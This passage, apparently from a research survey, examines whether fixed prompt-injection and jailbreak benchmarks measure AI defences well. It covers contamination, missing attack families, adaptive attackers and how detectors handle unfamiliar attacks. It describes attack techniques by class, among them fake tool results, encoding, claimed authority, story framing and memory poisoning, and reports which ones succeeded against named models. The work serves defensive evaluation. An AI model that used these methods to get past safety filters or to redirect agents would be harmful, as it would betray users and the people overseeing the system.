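| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 22.9% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and the half of the benchmark without copies improved as much as the other half. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle rather than particular answers. Its score on another set of detective stories stayed flat, but that score was close to chance from the start, so the comparison is weak. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates either barely helped or did harm.

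In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed four duplicates of each item from one half of MuSR into 10,000 training examples, matching the rate they had estimated for MBPP. This raised three models' accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 percentage points compared with training on clean data.

If attacks behave like MuSR, training a defence on paraphrases of half a pool could also make it more resistant to the other half, without improving it against attacks from elsewhere. Deleting the near copies from the test would not remove this advantage. If attacks behave like ZebraLogic, there may be no such advantage. Fomin's results make the first possibility plausible for detectors, since the detectors tested did much better on datasets they had trained on.

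### Two readings of one low score

Suppose a vendor tunes a filter on b3 and then tests it on Jain and colleagues' newly generated attacks. The mean similarity between the two sets is 0.14. Since b3 is the filter's training data, the low score is some evidence that the new attacks haven't leaked into it. But b3 is also a benchmark, and for someone evaluating it as a test pool, the same score could mean that it lacks attacks like the new ones.

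| Low similarity to | Suggests | But |
|---|---|---|
| A defence's training data | The defence has not seen these attacks | A low mean can hide near copies, and the vendor may have used other data |
| A test pool | The pool may lack attacks of this kind | The attacks may differ only in topic, scenario, length or language |

An encoder may not recognise that two attacks share a technique, which is a problem for both readings. For example, the filter may have learned from b3 to detect attacks that claim false authority. New attacks that use this technique would then be a weaker test than they seem, and b3 would already cover a technique it appears to lack.

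Even a nearest-neighbour search gives evidence only about the data that researchers can search. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attack has leaked, and that a search of the whole training set would find a match for 90% of leaked attacks and a false match for 3% of the others. If the search finds no match, the chance of a leak falls to about 2.5%. If researchers can search only a random half of the training data, it falls only to about 12%. If the data is secret, the chance stays at 20%.

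### Why secret training data leaves public pools in doubt

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of leaks. One method is to compare a model's results on tests published before and after its training data ends. For attacks, a difference could instead mean that the newer attacks are harder or use another style, as in Young's study. Ravaut and colleagues also cite work on coding in which models didn't always do worse on newer tests.

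Another method checks whether a model can recite test items. This may miss a model trained on paraphrases, because it never saw the exact wording. A safety-trained model may also refuse to repeat an attack it has seen many times. Finding no signs of a leak therefore doesn't show that a public pool stayed out of the training data.

A developer's assurance that it removed test items helps, but developers can make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in Olmo 3's training data, although Olmo 3's developers had filtered the data and reported a ZebraLogic score. Outsiders could discover the error only because the data was public, and the developers have since fixed it.

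Keeping attacks private lowers the risk, which is one reason MLCommons doesn't disclose its attack set. But testing a model through its provider's service sends the attacks to the provider. If new attacks are written for each test, exact copies can't have existed earlier except by coincidence, though paraphrases can. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a 50-item test for their detector and acknowledged partial leakage, because the model might have reproduced public attack patterns.

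## Do fixed attack pools miss whole families of attack?

Keeping a pool secret protects it from contamination, but the pool can still leave out whole families of attack, as many public pools do. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis reported that the benchmarks researchers commonly use to test agents contain only two to four of six broad classes of technique. They found this by labelling how each attack works, which an embedding comparison like the one that gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14 can't do.

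### How gaps arise

Designers usually start from the attacks they can get. Damianakis and Psounis built their corpus from 20 public datasets whose licences allow redistribution. They note that English is overrepresented and that the indirect injections disproportionately target email assistants. The largest collections stay private, such as the over 40 million submissions to Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model. An attack family enters a public corpus only if somebody wrote attacks of that kind, released them and chose a suitable licence.

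Copying spreads one designer's omissions to other benchmarks. The 13 benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled list 5,222 attack templates in total, but only 4,663 are distinct. Most of the repeats probably come from TaskTracker and SEP, two datasets with almost the same mix of techniques, so a defence that does well on both may have passed much the same test twice.

Designers also filter their attacks, usually by success against the models available at the time. b3 contains the attacks that did best against seven models, and MHJ contains only conversations in which the attack succeeded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tried each attack with several settings on about 15 development prompts and kept the settings that worked best against Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

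Such a filter can remove an entire family of attacks. Suppose a designer has 50 role-play attacks that succeed in 40% of attempts against an older model, and 50 encoded attacks that succeed in 5% because the model often can't decode them. If the designer keeps the ten most successful attacks, the pool will probably contain no encoded ones. A newer model that decodes fluently could be far more vulnerable to encoded attacks, but testing it with this pool wouldn't reveal that.

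Fixed pools also go out of date. The MLCommons researchers couldn't always reproduce published success rates, and they suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to attacks from several years ago. Exact wordings may go out of date fastest. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected verbatim copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they kept each jailbreak's mechanism and rewrote its text.

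Chang and colleagues ran 40 of AgentDojo's original cases against a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed the content of the agent's work but not its choice of actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded (17.5%). The rewriting often changed the attacker's goal as well, so the difference can't be due only to outdated wording in the original attacks. But a developer who tested only the original cases might have concluded that the model was safe.

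Fixed pools also miss attacks on abilities that agents gained later. For example, a pool collected before agents had long-term memory couldn't have included attacks that plant a false rule in that memory.

### Which techniques the benchmarks contain

PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy in *SoK*, has six classes. Each class corresponds to one part of the text that an attacker can change while keeping the request the same. An attack can belong to several classes.

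| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for instance by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for instance with a fake tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is, for instance by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for instance by claiming authority | 29% | 67% |
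| Scenario framing | The situation, for instance by setting it in a story | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for instance by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The benchmark column covers all 4,663 distinct templates. The other column covers a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Several defences protected the assistant, and attackers could adjust their attempts to get past them.

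The language model that assigned the labels had to quote the words that justified each one. A researcher also labelled 300 of the texts by hand, without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the narrower techniques, on a scale where 1 means identical labels. The score for the classes is somewhat inflated because nearly every attack contains instruction manipulation, so there was little room to disagree about that class. The researcher had also helped design the taxonomy, so someone else might apply it differently.

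The researchers count a class as present if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By this rule, ASB and another agent suite, InjecAgent, contain two classes, instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and a newer suite, AgentDyn, contain those two plus social engineering and obfuscation. None of the four has any templates with scenario framing, so their scores don't measure how a model handles a false instruction set in a story. Only two of the 13 benchmarks cover all six classes with true injections, and both are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

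Part of the large gap between the benchmarks and the competition comes from one dataset, ASB, which supplies 43% of the benchmark templates, all built from five wrappers. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates with social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, not far below the competition's 67%. The other two gaps are still large. Structural spoofing appears in about 32% of the remaining benchmark templates, compared with 76% in the competition, and obfuscation appears in about 9%, compared with 69%.

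The competition figures also cover everything people tried, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal. Attackers who know that a filter will read their text have an obvious reason to disguise it, and they may do so even when the disguise doesn't help. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the finding comes from a single competition and needs repeating elsewhere.

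### Which combinations of properties they contain

Chang and colleagues published a different kind of audit in November 2026. They describe each attack by nine yes-or-no properties:

- whether it arrives through a source the system trusts
- whether the attacker splits it over several inputs
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person could read it without decoding or translating it
- whether it takes effect only under a stated condition
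- whether it aims to change the agent's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the user's topic
- whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content
- whether it lets the user's task finish correctly

They labelled nine benchmarks by hand, chosen for variety and not as a complete survey. The unit they labelled varied by benchmark. For AgentDojo, it was each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal. For LLMail-Inject, it was each of the competition's four scenarios, not its 208,095 individual attacks. AgentPI's data wasn't public, so they relied on the description in its paper.

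Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, such as "hidden and conditional" or "visible and unconditional", for a total of 144. Of these, 19 (13.2%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations paired two of the less common values, such as hidden, split and conditional. Of the 36 such combinations, 15 were missing (42%), compared with 4 of the other 108.

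Covering all 144 pairs of property values is a weak standard. Each attack contains 36 of these pairs, and if every combination of properties is possible, six well-chosen attacks are enough to include them all. A full description of an attack uses all nine properties, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types. Nine benchmarks could cover every pair and still leave out most of these types.

The count of 19 could also be too low. Chang and colleagues treated combinations that involve encoded instructions differently, because anyone can produce one by encoding an existing attack. Requiring an actual example of each combination might reveal more gaps. Attacks that plant something in an agent's memory are harder to add, because the benchmark's simulated agent must first have a memory.

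A single benchmark leaves much larger gaps than these. The rarer properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them. StepJack, for instance, covers attacks split over several inputs, and Trojan Hippo covers conditional attacks on memory.

### How far the results depend on the taxonomy

Most of the nine properties in the audit by Chang and colleagues concern the attack's goal, scenario or delivery channel, while PIAtlas, by design, classifies only technique. A missing combination in the first audit is therefore usually not a missing attack family. The same benchmark can look narrow in one audit and varied in the other. AgentDojo has no scenario framing, but its cases vary a lot in how they relate to the user's topic and in what they try to change. LLMail-Inject contains five of the six PIAtlas classes, but its attacks use only four scenarios.

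Small changes within one taxonomy matter too. Damianakis and Psounis say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense. The 5% rule is also a choice, so the table shows what happens at 10%.

| Benchmark | Templates | Classes present, 5% rule | Classes present, 10% rule | Classes present after the merger, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
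| InjecAgent | 105 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |

The result for ASB and InjecAgent holds in every version. AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover one fewer class under the stricter rule because only four templates across the two use obfuscation. With the merger, they lack only output coercion. A percentage rule also favors small benchmarks, because one template is enough for a class to count in AgentDyn, while about seven templates with scenario framing are not enough in TaskTracker.

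Broad classes can hide missing families. The four obfuscated templates in AgentDojo and AgentDyn all present the instruction as data for a tool. None uses a cipher, but the benchmarks still count as covering obfuscation. A finer taxonomy would show that gap, but with very fine categories, almost every text would have its own and every benchmark would seem to miss nearly everything. A score such as "four of six" therefore means little without a list of what is missing. A claim that a benchmark has no attacks set in a story is easier to check, because a reader can look for one in the templates.

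Damianakis and Psounis tested whether PIAtlas's six classes are enough by comparing them with 44 earlier classification schemes. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one class and 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence for six classes than it seems, because the labelling rules place any injection that fits no other class under instruction manipulation. An attack that used an unfamiliar technique would probably go there, so the benchmark would appear to cover it.

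### Missing families and missing adaptation

A pool could contain every known family and still make a model look safer than it is, because a fixed text can't change in response to a refusal. The September version of *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much this can matter. Jain and colleagues calculated what the ASR across their 945 battles would have been if they had stopped counting after fewer rounds. The table gives the share of each target's 315 battles that the attacker had won by each round.

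| Scored up to round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit the cost.

Some of the increase would occur even if the attacker didn't adapt, because it gets 15 attempts instead of one. If each attempt independently had the first round's success rate of 0.32%, the attacker would win about 4.7% of battles within 15 rounds. The actual rate was 11.4%. However, only three attacks succeeded in the first round, so the true starting rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, in which case repetition alone could produce a rate of about 13%.

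Jain and colleagues therefore tested this directly. They gave one group of attackers their earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, and gave the other group none of this. Both groups had up to 15 attempts per battle. The attackers with this information won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won 0 of 36. Two of the 13 wins were doubtful because the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still clear without them, at 11 wins to 0.

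The size of the advantage is less certain. The test covered three scenarios and two attacker models. With a history, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. An attacker without a history has no record of what it has already tried, so it may send nearly the same text 15 times. Part of the advantage could therefore come from avoiding repetition, and not all of it from learning how the target responds. A third group that saw its own attempts but not the replies would separate these two effects.

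The target's memory of earlier attempts also affects how often the attacker wins. In the main battles, the target had no such memory. In another test, with an Opus attacker and three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) against targets without this memory and 17 of 54 (31.5%) against targets with it. The attacker's instructions were the same in both cases.

Jain and colleagues replayed their 62 winning attack sequences, without further adaptation, three times against each of three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials (125 of 186) against the model each had originally beaten and in 11.8% (44 of 372) against the other two.

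More than half of those 44 successes were transfers from GPT-5.4 to Gemini. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Without the transfers from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, the success rate across models would be about 5%.

This also applies to attack pools, which are saved attacks too. If a pool written against one model rarely beats another, the second model may resist the techniques in the pool, or it may resist only their wording. In the second case, an adaptive attacker could reword the attacks and succeed with the same techniques. Damianakis and Psounis report in *AUTOPI* that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers could adapt to them.

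Adaptation does not guarantee coverage, however. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a model is only as robust as its resistance to the technique that works best against it. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best possible attacker who uses only techniques from class c. If researchers test the classes in a set S, and C is the set of all classes, then

lowest R(c) in S ≥ lowest R(c) in C

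Suppose the library assistant survives attacks that use false authority in 90% of scenarios, fiction in 80% and encoding in 40%. Researchers who test only authority and fiction would put its worst-case survival rate at 80%, however well their attackers adapted, but the true worst case across all three is 40%.

Even an attacker that is free to use any technique may not find the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular form of structural spoofing. An attacker with a higher success rate can also find fewer kinds of vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis describe tests of an automated attacker called ASPIRE, in which a version that only refined what already worked had an attack success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities.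 A version that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

Jain and colleagues note that their attacker models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so human red teamers can pursue strategies that the models won't. Newly generated attacks may therefore lack families of attack that people have already added to a pool.

### What fixed pools are good for

Fixed pools make comparisons easier because every model faces the same texts. Even Jain and colleagues, whose benchmark generates attacks live, present the two approaches as complementary. Researchers can also read a public pool before a test and find what it lacks, as both audits did, which they can't do with attacks generated during the test.

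Fixed attacks also take fewer model calls. The 945 battles required about 26,000 calls, or 28 per battle, because both the attacker and the target responded in every round. Replaying a saved sequence took about seven calls per trial, and each attack in a pool of single attacks takes one call to the target.

A pool can also serve as a minimum standard. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, use theirs this way to test whether leading models refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. They argue that a model that fails the test lacks protections other companies already use, though passing doesn't show that a model is secure. A pool with gaps can still support the conclusion drawn from a failure, because an attack that works reveals a real weakness whatever else the pool leaves out.

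The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public jailbreaks. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the others modify it, disguise it or follow it up. The blocks combine into over 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer composed another 500. They tested every model on attacks from the same two sets, in stages, and tried only the more promising attacks on the full list of requests. An attack counted as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

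| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be about 0.3%, so a space of 100 million could contain 300,000 universal attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out attackers that adapt to the target, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models, because running them on every request would have cost too much.

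The results for Grok and Gemini show that the number of attack families in a test is a poor measure of its difficulty. The random set and the expert's set both spread their attacks evenly over the 23 core strategies, and the random set included many building blocks that the expert left out. Yet 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. Adding one weak example of each missing family would increase the number of families a pool covers without making the test much harder to pass.

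### The MLCommons design

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI, chose the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark to cover a taxonomy of eight categories, which divide into 17 narrower mechanisms. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the benchmark has at least one attack in every category but doesn't cover every mechanism. The researchers take all their attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so the benchmark can't include a family that nobody has reported.

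The benchmark has 12 attacks, each belonging to one mechanism, so at least five of the 17 mechanisms have no attack. The researchers left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the automated judge, so the results leave at least six mechanisms untested. If that attack was the only one in its category, the results cover seven categories instead of eight. The researchers accept that representative coverage would, in principle, require an attack for every mechanism, and they plan to add more. The current version also excludes agents and multi-turn attacks.

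To separate the effect of the attacks from a model's general tendency to give unsafe answers, the researchers send each of 264 harmful requests both plainly and inside an attack. The main score is the difference:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These three may have recognised the form of the attack and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered request. The researchers say these cases need further study.

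MLCommons publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the combined results for each category. It withholds the identity and exact wording of the attacks so that developers can't tune models to them and attackers can't copy them. Authorised auditors can examine the full records, and one member organisation has already reviewed how the attacks work. Everyone else, including companies that rely on the score, can see which categories the benchmark is meant to cover, but not which mechanisms it omits or whether the attack in a given category is a strong example.

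## Are attacks unlike the known ones more likely to succeed?

A gap in a pool is most dangerous when the missing attacks would succeed more often than those in the pool. If the library's pool has no attacks written in Welsh, but the assistant resists them as well as it resists all the others, adding some would barely change the assistant's score. Distance from a pool is therefore a useful warning only if distant attacks tend to succeed where the pool's attacks fail. Distant attacks don't always succeed. Jain and colleagues' opening attempts had low similarity to all six benchmarks and almost never worked.

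### New to the benchmark, the defence or the model

Suppose a visitor sends the assistant a forged order in Welsh. The order is new to the benchmark if the librarians' pool has nothing like it, new to the defence if the vendor never trained the filter on anything like it, and new to the target model if the developer never trained the model on anything like it. Comparing the order with the pool tests only the first kind of novelty, but the other two are more likely to cause a failure. The vendor may have trained the filter on thousands of Welsh attacks that the librarians never collected.

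Most of the evidence concerns detectors, because developers seldom publish the training data of leading models. Damianakis and Psounis give one example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 published detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and code. AgentDojo supplies tool outputs, such as calendar entries. τ-bench supplies tool outputs from simulated customer service, and Liu added attacks from InjecAgent to its product names. The table gives the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught, with each detector's threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

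| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to draw conclusions from the small difference, but training on the text of an attack clearly gave PIGuard no large advantage.

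Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that contain injections. Horizon-Labs had trained on other documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. For these two detectors, an unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than unfamiliar attack text. Researchers who embed only the attacker's words would miss differences in format.

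### Defences tested on attacks held out of their training

A direct way to test a defence against unfamiliar attacks is to leave some attacks out of its training data and see how many it catches. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, withheld encoded instructions, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. The detector's accuracy was 75.5% on a test of 418 harmless prompts and 811 attacks, 488 of which were of the withheld types. The same kind of detector scored 100% when it was trained and tested on random parts of one collection. That score partly reflects overlap between training and test prompts, as 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

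In repeated runs, every attack that the detector missed belonged to a withheld type. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. The test had only eight attacks in other languages. Adding 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of these two types and harmless prompts.

On prompts with new structures, the 24 examples raised the detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The detector had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack. ProtectAI v2, a published detector, caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's main test, but it also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts with new structures. High detection of an unfamiliar family of attacks may therefore mean only that the detector flags anything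 in that form.

Fomin held out whole datasets and repeated the test with detectors built on four language models. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower than when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, changed the overall results by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

Researchers can also hold out attacks by date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on jailbreaks from one month of 2023 and tested it on jailbreaks from the following months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, though it still caught about 19 in 20 of the later jailbreaks.

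Detectors sometimes catch unfamiliar attacks almost as well as familiar ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. One likely reason is that all four families share the goal of making a model reveal its system prompt, which a detector can recognise even when the technique is new to it.

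### Does distance predict which attacks get through?

These tests only divide attacks into familiar and unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether the most distant attacks are the most dangerous. One of Fomin's results suggests that distance alone doesn't determine how dangerous an attack is. When InjecAgent was held out, a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The texts were the same, so a separate encoder would have placed them at the same distance from the training data in both cases.

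Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, studied distance more directly by holding out eleven jailbreak methods in turn and measuring how far each was from the nearest known method. They measured distance using the target model's internal activity instead of text embeddings. The distance had a correlation of 0.98 with how often their monitor recognised the attacks as new. But the monitor uses the same distances to decide whether an attack is new, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. It doesn't show that distant attacks succeed more often.

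Qian and colleagues also replayed streams of attacks that switched to an unknown method, and assumed that a stricter review would stop every prompt after an alarm. Adding a monitor to either of two existing detectors stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Of every 100 extra prompts sent for review, 5 to 8 were successful attacks that the detector alone would have missed. This rate would show that new attacks are more dangerous only if it were higher than the rate among prompts that raised no alarm.

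A company can still use distance to choose which conversations staff should review. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in commercial use that calculates each conversation's average cosine distance from its ten nearest training texts. It flags conversations that score higher than 99% of the training texts. If 100,000 ordinary conversations resembled the training data, about 1,000 would exceed this threshold. The system therefore groups the flagged conversations and passes only groups of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users discuss, or noise.

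The alarm is meant to flag new harmful subjects. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques by hand because Ming and colleagues think automatic detection of them is unreliable.

The most direct test would measure each attack's embedding distance from a defence's training data and check whether the defence misses distant attacks more often, holding goal, length and format constant. A search found no study of jailbreak or injection detectors that did this.

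### Training on two templates

Novelty also matters when developers train a model on generated attacks, because a generator may keep producing the same few kinds. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis) cites an experiment in which such training raised the attack success rate on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The experiment is from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

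The training set combined fixed attacks with new ones that the automated attacker RL-Hammer generated against a small model, Qwen3-4B. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. The model trained on this set resisted familiar attacks better, but its attack success rate (ASR) on an InjecAgent template absent from the training data rose by 5 points. ASR is the share of AgentDojo test cases in which an attack succeeds. Fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, so the rise amounts to at most 21 cases and could be due to chance.

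However, He and colleagues also report that the average ASR over unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, apparently for the same models before and after training. The ASR of a search method that rewrites attacks until they work fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Narrow training therefore seems to have helped against most unseen attacks, while possibly making one family more successful. It also made the model less useful, reducing the share of tasks it completed with no attack present from 61.9% to 49.5%.

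Better protection against one family of attacks can weaken protection against another. Tehabsim and colleagues found this when they changed the example attacks that some jailbreak detectors use for comparison. A detector's overall score can be good even when it has become worse at detecting some families.

### Are new attacks made of old parts?

An attack can also look new because it combines familiar techniques in an unfamiliar way. He and colleagues summarise *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an analysis of jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues, as finding that later attacks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite the same work as showing that covering more skills in training improves resistance to unseen attacks, even when the amount of training data stays the same.

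He and colleagues use a related method, dictionary learning, to look for the parts of injections. A language model first describes how each attack works, and an encoder embeds the description instead of the attack itself. An algorithm then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can reproduce all the descriptions, by minimising

½‖X − VA‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in A)

Here X holds the embedded descriptions, V the basic strategies and A the amount of each strategy in each attack. The first term penalises poor reproductions, and the second penalises using many strategies per attack. One strategy the algorithm found is to pretend that the user's task is finished, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.

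An attack that only combines known strategies can still look distant from every attack in the pool. Suppose a pool contains one attack for each basic strategy, and the embeddings of these attacks are at right angles. A new attack that mixes k of the strategies equally has a similarity of 1/√k to each of the k attacks. For a mixture of four, the nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.5, far below a threshold such as 0.80. Such mixtures are common, as Damianakis and Psounis report that the median attack template in the benchmarks they studied combines three techniques.

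Results over time offer some independent support. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, with human labels from the first month only. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining could work only because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly. However, the researchers simulated part of the data by sampling jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, so popular ones may have recurred and made jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they do. The data also excludes automated attacks and attackers who try to evade the detector. The researchers warn that this retraining fails on completely novel attacks.

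How many attacks count as recombinations of old parts depends on how broadly the parts are defined. A part as broad as "gives the model a reason to obey" would fit a great many attacks, and calling them all old would reveal little. Attacks made only of old parts can also beat a defence. Ciphers are an old trick, but Akhi's detector missed most of the encoded attacks when its training data contained none.

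He et al. tested whether generating less familiar strategies produces better training data. They ran their attack generator with and without a reward for strategies that the existing dictionary explained poorly. In each run, they repeatedly trained new defenders on the generated attacks and tested them on ChatInject, an attack family absent from the training data. Without the reward, the generated attacks became more familiar and ChatInject's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 20% to 25%. With the reward, the attacks became less familiar and the ASR fell from 50% to 20%. The second run started from a much worse defender, so the small final difference between the runs, 5 points, is better evidence than the 30-point fall.

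### The trade-off between novelty and success

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024), Lal, Lahoti and colleagues had attack generators write toxic online comments. Each comment had to fool a classifier, Google's Perspective API, and belong to a type absent from the examples the generator started with. The types were kinds of toxic content, such as threats and insults, not attack techniques.

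The researchers left out each of five types in turn and gave the generators 25 comments of other types to rewrite. WordNet swaps words for synonyms, and Polyjuice uses a small language model to alter phrases. In Discover-Adapt, a large language model names another kind of toxicity, then rewrites the comment to include it. The table shows the results when the missing type was attacks on people's identity. The last column shows the share expected to meet both conditions if they were unrelated, which is the product of the two separate rates.

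| Method | Fooled the classifier | New type | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

No method met both conditions more than 5.4% of the time for any type. In all 15 combinations of these three methods and five types, the share that met both was lower than it would be if the two conditions were independent. Texts of the new type therefore fooled the classifier less often than the other texts did. However, the samples were small, and the model that judged the types was right only 76% to 86% of the time.

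It also makes sense, because adding obscenity to an insult makes it a new type relative to the starting comment but easier to recognise as toxic. Lal and colleagues removed each type only from the starting comments. They didn't retrain the defence, Perspective, which had probably been trained on all five types.

Generators have since become much better at finding varied attacks that work. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the different versions of AUTOPI together succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios. The full version succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques on its list, while the three rival attackers succeeded with at most 22. AUTOPI takes its techniques from a published list rather than discovering them, so this isn't a repeat of the 2024 test. Its success also depends heavily on the target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, none of the four attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios.

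More varied attacks can still be less successful. ASPIRE's exploring version found more vulnerabilities but had a lower ASR. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar trade-off with AUTOPI. Rewriting a strong, familiar template needed fewer attempts to succeed than working through the list, but used fewer techniques. With a weak template, rewriting needed more attempts and still used fewer techniques.

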